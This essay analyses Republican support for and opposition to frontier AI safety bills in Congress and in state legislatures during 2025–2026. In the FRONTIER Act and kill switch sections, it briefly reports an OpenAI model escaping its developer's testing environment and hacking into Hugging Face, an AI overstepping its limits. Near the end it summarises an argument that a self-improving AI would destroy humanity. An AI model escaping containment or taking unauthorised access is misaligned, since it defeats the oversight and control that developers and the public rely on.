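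The White House sent Congress an outline for a national AI law in March 2026, and five House Republican leaders promised to act on it. One of them, Jim Jordan, had run the inquiry into AI censorship, but their joint statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), gives beating China as a reason for Congress to act. Republicans soon disagreed over the details, including children's safety, copyright and data centres (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026).

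### Hawley's testing bill

While most of Congress argued about state laws, a few Republicans sponsored federal rules for frontier AI. Hawley was the first. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and evaluate the risk of serious incidents. These incidents include loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill would require developers to take part, which goes further than the voluntary review Trump set up in June 2026.

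Hawley is close to the best kind of evidence against the strong version. He had for years accused technology companies of silencing conservatives, and in 2019 he proposed that large platforms prove their political neutrality or lose their legal immunity for what users post. He still wanted the government to test AI models. In September 2026 he described the bill modestly, saying he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

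### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The first broad attempt in the House was a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined them, along with two Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. Private auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre, would check them, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

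In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that has little to do with catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how closely it follows SB 53. It has the same computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The duties increase with the size of the developer:

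- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion must also keep a licensed outside body on hand to judge continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

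A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the outside body finds that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The commerce secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, first for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment and then for 90 days at a time on written findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can appeal to the courts.

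SB 53 gives California no such power to stop a model. However, the FRONTIER Act would also limit federal power by barring every other federal official from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. A Republican who disliked regulation could therefore see some value in replacing improvised orders with a procedure that has deadlines and appeals.

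The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but states could keep laws that protect minors and laws on how businesses use AI. The act would displace SB 53 but leave in place most of what Blackburn had defended.

The three Republican sponsors gave reasons unrelated to speech. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. Franklin stressed that the bill would spare start-ups, which answers David Sacks's earlier complaint about Anthropic's lobbying. Houchin cited an incident that week in which an advanced AI system "broke out of its own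 developer's testing environment". The system, an OpenAI model, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The kill switch bills

The same incident featured in a second bill introduced on July 23. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

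The House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. These thresholds are much lower than those in SB 53, and the department would act after harm or loss of control had occurred, while SB 53 makes developers plan for a risk in advance.

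Moran explained his support in terms of stewardship, which he said meant "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). He had also introduced a bill in June that would make developers report AI incidents (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

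Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security switch off a chatbot, even though the department includes CISA, the agency that Senate Republicans had called an unaccountable censor. Anyone who took the committee's warning about CISA seriously would hesitate to give its parent department that power, even for good reasons. In September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican, planned his own kill switch bill, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it.

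### Cruz and the Senate draft

Cruz changed his position more than any other senior Republican. In 2025 he led the fight for the moratorium, and his committee warned that new AI agencies might become censors. By the summer of 2026 he was urging Congress to deal with catastrophic risk. In September he wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear dangers with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

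*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes proposals under discussion. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also gain the power to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. These powers resemble the licensing that Sacks had feared a few months earlier, when he persuaded Trump to call off a voluntary review.

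The negotiators had not published a text, and Cruz had not committed to all of these terms. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which would give him part of the preemption he had failed to win in 2025. A senator who cared mainly about overriding state laws might accept federal testing in exchange. The OpenAI incident and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had also given him new reasons to take the danger seriously. Whatever his motives, he took part in the talks despite his earlier warnings about censorship.

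Thune had changed less. His staff told Roll Call that the draft built on a bill he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. He was therefore working on federal AI rules with the same Democrat before and after Trump's order against woke AI. This is a rare comparison over time, and it shows no drop in his support, although one senator is little evidence about a whole party.

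The talks did not go well. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to another report, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Some of the resistance came from Democrats. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

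By September 29 the negotiations had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

| Proposal | Republicans behind it | Main power or duty | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Hawley | Energy Department tests advanced AI | Sponsors pressing for a vote, September 2026 |
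| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Safety plans and outside audits | Frontier provisions developed into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In House committees, September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Moran | Shutdown ability; Homeland Security orders | Introduced |
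| Senate draft, September 2026 | Cruz, Thune | Duty of care; possible power to block releases | Talks stalled, September 29 |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was pending before Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). After the November elections, Congress has only the lame-duck session left to pass these bills. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

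### What Republican critics objected to

Republican critics could have objected to these bills on censorship grounds, but the reported objections do not include that argument. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas representative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when asked about the June draft. He was objecting on behalf of the states and could still have approved of the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that NetChoice, an industry group, complained that the audits might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies in general.

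More Republicans stated their positions in September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the fears were overstated. He said companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium on developing AI would mean losing "our edge to China", though none of the bills in the table proposes one. Trump called the issue a "hoax", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

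Other Republicans were milder. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that any solution was ready for a vote and pointed to a crowded calendar. Their reasons match the rival explanations, China and dislike of regulation. Loyalty to Trump may also matter, because few Republicans would want to take a difficult vote on a bill he had suggested he would not sign.

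In July 2025 NewsBusters attacked a "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, arguing that it would give platforms a reason to remove conservative posts about gender and abortion. It warned readers against politicians who used "safety" as a cudgel. Fourteen months later, Senate negotiators proposed a duty of care for AI developers in the name of safety, with government auditors and perhaps a power to block releases. This was an obvious place to repeat the censorship argument, so its absence suggests that the argument had not turned Republicans against safety rules of every kind.

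The silence is not conclusive, because news reports quote only a few members at a time and most Republicans have never had to take a position, since no bill has reached the floor. A vote might prompt members to make the argument, especially if a bill gave an official broad discretion over which models the public may use.

The censorship complaint may also have done some damage indirectly. A current law protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, and the June draft would have extended it until 2035. Roll Call reports that political objections to CISA had helped delay a long-term renewal. If those objections included the charge of censorship, the complaint may have delayed a useful security measure that does not regulate what chatbots can say.

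## How Republican state legislators voted on frontier safety bills

Congress has not voted on a frontier safety bill, but the legislatures of New York (June 2025), California (September 2025) and Illinois (May 2026) have each passed one. Democrats control all three and did not need Republican votes, but the roll calls show whether Republicans voted yes, voted no or did not vote.

Some official roll calls give vote totals but not legislators' parties. For these, subtracting the number of Democratic seats from the yes votes gives the minimum number of Republicans who voted yes. In the Illinois House, for example, Democrats hold 78 of the 118 seats and SB 315 received 110 yes votes, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. The true figure is higher if any Democrat was absent.

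| Vote | Yes–no | Democratic seats | Republican seats | Fewest Republican yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Senate, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58–1 | 41 | 22 | 21 |
| New York Assembly, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 119–22 | 103 | 47 | 16 |
| California Senate, early SB 53, May 2025 | 37–0 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| California Assembly, final SB 53, September 2025 | 59–7 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| California Senate, final SB 53, September 2025 | 29–8 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
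| Illinois Senate, SB 315, May 2026 | 52–5 | 40 | 19 | 12 |
| Illinois House, SB 315, May 2026 | 110–0 | 78 | 40 | 32 |

The figure for the New York Senate comes from names in the official record; arithmetic alone would give 17. The minimum for the last two California votes is zero because Democrats had enough seats to cast every yes vote, though some Republicans may also have voted yes.

### New York's RAISE Act

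The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed on June 12, 2025 covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a page from a bill-tracking service. Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and put safeguards in place against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or injuries, or about $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

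Jeremy Cooney was the only senator to vote against RAISE, and Open States, a site that tracks legislatures, lists him as a Democrat. The New York State Senate's transcript, *Regular Session* (2025), does not list supporters, because the secretary read out only the names of senators voting no. But 59 senators voted on RAISE, and 59 also voted on several party-line bills later that day, when the secretary named 21 Republicans voting no. None of those 21 opposed RAISE, so all of them voted for it. Two Republicans, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, also co-sponsored it.

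There was no debate, and only the sponsor, the Brooklyn Democrat Andrew Gounardes, spoke, after the roll call had begun. He told his colleagues that he was "not talking about your chatbots" but about the most powerful systems, and he mentioned chemical and biological weapons. He also cited Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for such rules in The New York Times the week before.

On the day of the RAISE vote, Senate Republicans voted as a bloc against new judicial districts, a state loan to the city of Dunkirk, and a bill to stop employers from making workers repay training costs. Borrello, who co-sponsored RAISE, argued at length that the training bill would hurt businesses like his own. These objections make inattention a less likely explanation for the RAISE result, even though legislators passed hundreds of bills in the last days of the session. If Senate Republicans regarded "AI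 safety" as a code word for censorship, at least one of them should have objected to a bill with those words in its name.

The Assembly passed RAISE the same day by 119 to 22, and Republicans there were less united. At least 16 of the 47 must have voted yes. If all 22 opponents were Republicans, at most 25 did, which would put support between a third and just over half of the party's members.

Republicans in the Assembly and the Senate had heard the same complaints about woke AI, so those complaints cannot easily explain why one group voted unanimously and the other did not. The difference more likely came from how each chamber handled the bill or how many of its members had followed it.

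The reported objections came mainly from industry. Technology companies and their trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle innovation, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025). Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, wanted the state to regulate specific uses of AI instead, such as decisions about health care. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. So the Republicans who supported it in June voted for a stricter text than the one she settled on.

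### Illinois and the question of auditors

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, places much the same duties as SB 53 on the same large developers. It is stricter than the other two laws in requiring an annual independent audit. Developers must also file disclosure statements and pay fees, but private citizens cannot sue under the act.

Republicans concentrated on the bill's third-party audits. At a committee hearing on May 13, 2026, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the bill did not say who could carry them out. He saw nothing in it to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The criticism was fair, because an audit by an unqualified person would cost the developer money and give the state very little information.

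The sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, filed amendments the following week that specified who may perform an audit, what it should cover and how auditors must protect a company's confidential information. The amendments also postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the act creates no civil liability. Schweikert attributes these changes to the state's emergency management agency, the campaign group Secure AI, Anthropic and the Senate Republicans.

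TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, feared that young companies would spend their money on lawyers. He also pointed out that Illinois was departing from the framework that the three states were supposed to share. These objections concern cost, vagueness and inconsistent state rules, not political speech.

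On May 21 the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. At least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted for it, and no more than 14 did if all five opponents were Republicans. The House vote was unanimous. The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that eight Republican senators and three Republican representatives became co-sponsors. Seven of the senators, including Curran, signed up after the Senate passed the bill. The House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, joined on the day of the House vote.

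The House's agreement on the bill was not routine either. On May 25, 29 members voted against waiving a procedural rule for the bill, but two days later nobody voted against the bill itself.

By then, complaints about AI censorship had circulated for three years, and Trump had attacked Anthropic as woke three months earlier. Anthropic testified for SB 315 and helped write its amendments, yet the leaders of both Republican caucuses co-sponsored the bill. If Anthropic's support were enough to turn Republicans against a bill, it should have done so here. OpenAI's testimony in support probably helped, since Republicans could vote yes knowing that at least two of the largest companies covered by the law had asked for it.

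The bills' names fit poorly with the weak version of the claim, which predicts that a proposal labeled "AI safety" will lose some Republican support. Illinois and New York both put "safety" in the title, and many Republicans voted for their bills. California called its law a transparency act, and its result was the most divided of the three relative to the size of its Senate's Republican caucus.

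### California, where the votes changed

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025, and approved the final version by 29 to 8 on September 13. Three of the 40 senators did not vote in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had voted for the bill in May. The totals in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) do not show the senators' parties.

The eight senators who opposed the final bill were probably all Republicans, which would leave only two Republican senators who could have supported it. In the Assembly, seven members voted no and 14 did not vote. If all seven no votes came from Republicans, anywhere from zero to 13 Republicans could have supported the bill. Not voting has the same practical effect as voting no, because a California bill needs a majority of all members to pass. Many legislators withhold their vote as a polite form of opposition, although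 some of the 14 may have been absent.

The bill changed substantially between May and September. The May version mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Whistleblower protection is a fairly mild frontier safety rule, and the bill did not yet require any company to publish a safety plan.

In June a working group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report on frontier models. On July 8 the bill's author, the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, drew on that report to add the main duties, which were to publish safety plans, report on new models, and report incidents to the state. The unanimous May vote is therefore weak evidence of how Republican senators felt about those duties.

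Wiener later weakened the new provisions to meet objections. The analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made after July. They included:

- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
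- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- stopping cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

The same committee voted on the bill before and after most of these changes. On July 16 it approved the stronger text 10 to 0, with five members not voting. On September 11 it approved the weaker text 12 to 1, with two not voting. The concessions seem to have won over some of the members who had not voted in July, though one member now voted no.

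Nobody had voted against SB 53 in committee or on the floor until another Assembly committee took it up on August 29. That timing is compatible with the strong version of the causal claim, because the bloc of opponents appeared after Trump signed his order against woke AI on July 23.

The sequence alone does not show that complaints about "woke AI" turned Republicans against SB 53. On the day he signed the order, Trump also published the AI Action Plan, which criticised burdensome state rules, so a California Republican who followed the president would have had a reason to oppose the bill that had nothing to do with chatbots. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended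 it further. The committee cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Most importantly, senators had not voted on the new duties before the September floor vote.

The text of SB 53 offers little evidence that concerns about censorship explain the vote. Wiener's late changes included an exemption for publicly available information, which ought to have pleased anyone worried about suppressing speech. The CalCompute section contained the phrase most likely to irritate a critic of DEI, "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, but CalCompute was already in the bill when the Senate passed it without opposition. David Sacks's remark linking the bill to woke AI came in October, too late to influence the vote.

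Roll calls don't record why legislators voted as they did, so the cause remains partly uncertain. New duties on companies, which business groups opposed, are enough to explain why a Republican would support the May bill and oppose the September one. The censorship argument may also have contributed, but showing that would require a floor speech or a letter from an opponent.

### The same senators on algorithmic discrimination

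New York is a better comparison because the same senators voted on both subjects on the same day. On June 12, 2025, the Senate considered RAISE and S1169A, known as the New York AI Act, on the same list of bills. The New York AI Act would regulate automated systems used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, education, housing and health care, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported it. Like Colorado's law, it is meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

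The Senate passed S1169A, a bill on discrimination, by 50 to 9. All nine opponents were Republicans who voted for RAISE. One of them, Borrello, had put his name to a bill on catastrophic risk, so his vote is what one would expect from a conservative who treats discrimination and catastrophic risk as separate issues.

| New York Senate bill, June 12, 2025 | Republicans for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|
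| RAISE Act, on catastrophic risk | 21 | 0 |
| S1169A, on algorithmic discrimination | 12 | 9 |

A later record in FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025) lists the vote on S1169A as 51 to 8, with Stephen Chan, one of the nine, in favor. By that count, 13 Republicans voted for the discrimination bill.

Complaints about woke AI could explain the gap between the two bills, but so could the number of businesses affected. RAISE applied to a handful of very large developers, most of them based in California. S1169A would reach ordinary employers, landlords and hospitals that use software to make decisions, and many of those are constituents of Republican senators. Another vote from that session points towards the second explanation. According to a New York State Senate vote list (2025), a bill on automated decisions by government agencies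 passed 59 to 0, so Republicans evidently did not object to rules on automated decisions when the state had to follow them.

More than half of the Republicans present, including their leader, Robert Ortt, voted for S1169A in June 2025. It was an anti-discrimination bill, the easiest kind of AI regulation to call woke. At that point, complaints about "woke AI" had not turned most of these Republicans against even this kind of bill.

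That support has since shrunk. The Assembly did not pass the bill in 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version 48 to 13 on June 3, 2026, with only nine Republicans voting yes. Ortt voted for it again, but four other Republicans who had supported it a year earlier did not: Palumbo, Pamela Helming, Jack Martins and Peter Oberacker.

Trump's order against state AI laws, which criticized Colorado, came between the two votes and may have persuaded some Republicans. The amendments may also have affected the vote, and a senator not listed as a supporter may have been absent. But if the complaint about woke AI reduced Republican support for any AI bill in New York, S1169A is the most plausible candidate. Nothing similar happened in Illinois, where Republicans voted for a frontier safety bill by a large margin in the same weeks.

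### What a minority party's vote is worth

Republicans in the New York, California and Illinois legislatures can pass or block little on their own. Voting for a popular bill that will pass anyway is an easy way to look concerned about AI, and it does not oblige them to defend the law later. The votes in New York and Illinois therefore do not show that Republicans would have written such laws themselves.

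But a Republican who thought frontier safety rules were a cover for censorship could also have voted no without political risk, and might have pleased conservative voters by doing so. If the strong version of the claim were true, many would have voted no, but none did in New York's Senate or the Illinois House. The votes are therefore decent evidence that most of these Republicans were not particularly hostile to the rules, though they reveal little about how hard these legislators would fight for them.

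In Illinois, Senate Republicans found a flaw in the bill's audit provision, asked for changes, got them, and then sponsored the amended bill. Legislators who want to kill a bill on principle don't usually help fix it, although a minority party will sometimes bargain when it expects to lose the vote.

A state under Republican control is a harder test of Republican support for safety rules, because the party's leaders decide whether a bill gets a vote, its members are responsible for the consequences, and a Republican White House may be watching.

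### Utah's HB 286

Utah came closest to such a test. Republicans hold about four-fifths of the seats in its House and had no general objection to AI laws. In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, which requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI.

Doug Fiefia's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, followed SB 53 in requiring frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and in protecting employees who reported safety concerns. It also required child protection plans. A House committee approved the bill unanimously before it reached the floor.

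In several private conversations over about two weeks, White House officials urged Fiefia not to move the bill forward, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on a source familiar with the conversations. They did not suggest amendments, and one official reportedly said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy.

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent a memo titled *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Apart from the heading, the memo is one sentence, in which the White House declares itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

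The memo does not mention censorship, ideological bias or woke AI. It also does not mention China, start-ups or a patchwork of state laws, and it gives no legal argument, so the absence of censorship is weaker evidence than it would be in a long document that set out several objections. Someone in the White House may have had complaints about woke AI in mind when writing "AI Agenda".

Still, to persuade Republican legislators in a conservative state, the memo relied on the president's authority rather than a warning about left-wing AI, even though they were likely to be receptive to such a warning.

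Days later the House debated the bill. Fiefia told members about Adam, a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot, and said the chatbot's maker had rushed the product out two weeks early and ignored its own safety protocols. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to circle the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside without defeating it. It never got a final vote. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said lawmakers would keep studying the legislation and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*.

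Fiefia replied to the White House that he appreciated its engagement but believed any responsible AI policy had to be based on "transparency, accountability, and clear guardrails." Parents RISE!, an advocacy group, accused "unelected officials in D.C." of trying to kill a bill that it considered the bare minimum.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that had supported HB 286, said the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill. She was not neutral, but the order of events supports her account. The committee had backed the bill without dissent, its sponsor was in the majority party, and the party's leaders shelved it within days of hearing from the White House. Loyalty to Trump, or a wish to avoid a fight with him, explains the reversal better than a sudden change of mind about the bill's contents.

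The Utah bill also complicates the distinction that conservatives often draw between protecting children and regulating AI developers. In December, Trump ordered his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws. Two months later, his staff opposed the Utah bill, which included child protection plans, and did not offer to accept those provisions on their own. The provisions also make the bill harder to interpret as evidence of legislators' views on catastrophic risk. Fiefia's main example on the floor was a boy harmed by a chatbot, and some of the committee members who voted for the bill may have cared about little besides protecting children.

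### The letter from 50 Republicans, and other Republican-run states

In early March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump about what had happened in Utah. They were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and other states to abandon bills on "mitigating risks at leading AI labs" and protecting the public, including young people, from AI's worst harms. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, they argued that state action is "fully consistent with conservative principles" and with Trump's aim of faster innovation.

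The letter's signatories did not defend themselves against a charge of censorship, presumably because they did not think they faced one. They made up a little over one per cent of the roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators. Others may have agreed but kept quiet, since Axios found that fear of angering the White House was discouraging Republicans in several states from pursuing AI safety bills.

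One signatory, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was revising a bill that would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. He planned to ask for the White House's views only once the bill was ready. That was a sensible precaution after Utah, and it suggests he saw the White House as an obstacle to manage.

In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights", which the state Senate passed in March 2026. The Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Most of the bill concerned chatbots, children and consumers, so it was not a frontier safety bill like SB 53. It is relevant mainly because, like Utah's bill, it was a Republican proposal and had strong support in one part of the state government, but failed when a legislative leader sided with the White House.

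No Republican-run state appears to have enacted a frontier safety law by early December 2026. Representative Trahan's office listed such laws in June and named only those of the three Democratic states. Most Republican-run legislatures had finished their regular sessions for the year by then.

Republicans vote for these rules in states where their votes don't affect the outcome, but have failed to pass them where their votes are decisive. A supporter of the strong version could fairly call this the most important fact about the states. But the reasons on record for the failure in Utah and Florida are the president's agenda and his objection to state laws. Republican leaders there had little to gain from defying him, because California's law already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans.

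A floor vote on a bill like HB 286 in a Republican-controlled legislature, without White House intervention, would be a cleaner test, but no such vote has taken place. Utah's legislature next meets in January 2027.

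## Conservatives who warn of losing control of AI

The 50 Republican state legislators who protested to Trump in March 2026 had allies among the president's best-known supporters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. In May, Bannon and dozens of others asked Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, which is more than California, New York or Illinois requires.

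Some conservatives who warn of losing control of AI have also accused technology companies of silencing conservatives. If that grievance turns people against frontier safety rules, it should have turned these conservatives against them too.

### Who fears what

Not every conservative critic of AI is afraid of losing control of it. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, places Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson in the populist camp with Bannon. But Greene objected to the moratorium as "a violation of state rights", and Woolf attributes no view on loss of control to Carlson. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that wants a cautious approach to the technology, told Woolf that the movement's worries fall into "two big buckets": immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and long-term and existential risks.

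| Person | Role | Main concerns | On losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Podcast host, former Trump strategist | Jobs, faith, the power of tech companies | Thinks the process cannot be reversed |
| Joe Allen | Writer who has worked on Bannon's podcast | Faith, machines surpassing people | Doubts that AI will bring collective ruin |
| Josh Hawley | Senator from Missouri | Jobs, children, the power of tech companies | Defines it in his testing bill |
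| Amy Kremer | Chair of Humans First, a conservative AI group | Children, jobs, distrust of tech companies | Warns that it threatens human extinction |
| Rachel Bovard | Organiser of the National Conservatism Conference | Human dignity, spiritual harm | Not "a complete doomer" |
| Michael Toscano | Institute for Family Studies | Children and family life | Signed a letter on frontier testing |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Georgia Republican | States' rights | Not her objection to the moratorium |

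### The religious objection

Bannon told Jon Stokes, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), that "we are summoning the demon" and that nobody could unwind the process once it had begun. Stokes takes him to mean the danger that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep improving itself until it was far more intelligent than any human, and would then wipe out humanity, probably as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares are atheists, while Bannon starts from the belief that God made people in his image and objects that "now this is man doing it".

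Joe Allen believes AI's builders want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". He objects to the attempt itself, which he told Woolf was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees the same objection among evangelicals, who believe that people hold a special place in creation and that nothing should supersede them.

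People who hold this objection would see even an AI that obeyed every order as a rival to man. No safety test could answer that objection, so they have more reason to want a ban than a testing programme. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who advised Trump early on, signed a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to disaster. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he thought the warnings of "doomers" might be exaggerated, but were compelling enough to build a movement on.

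Other religious conservatives want much less. In May 2025 a group of ministers told the White House that they wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, worried about preachers who let a chatbot write the whole sermon. Bovard has called transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, "an existential threat to human dignity", but she welcomes AI as a tool and wants America to stay ahead of its adversaries in developing it.

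### The populist objection

Populists worry that the owners of AI companies will take control. Steve Bannon asks whether "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". On his programme in November 2025, he said of the industry's leaders, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything" (clip posted by Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*, 2025).

Senator Josh Hawley made the same case to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He warned that AI was entrenching the world's most powerful people and said that humans were "creatures—not gods", according to *ICYMI* (2025), from his office. His examples were mostly about jobs and children. He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and Meta documents that had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with minors.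 But he also said that the government should "inspect all of these frontier AI systems", according to the fuller text in The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech's Copyright Theft* (2025).

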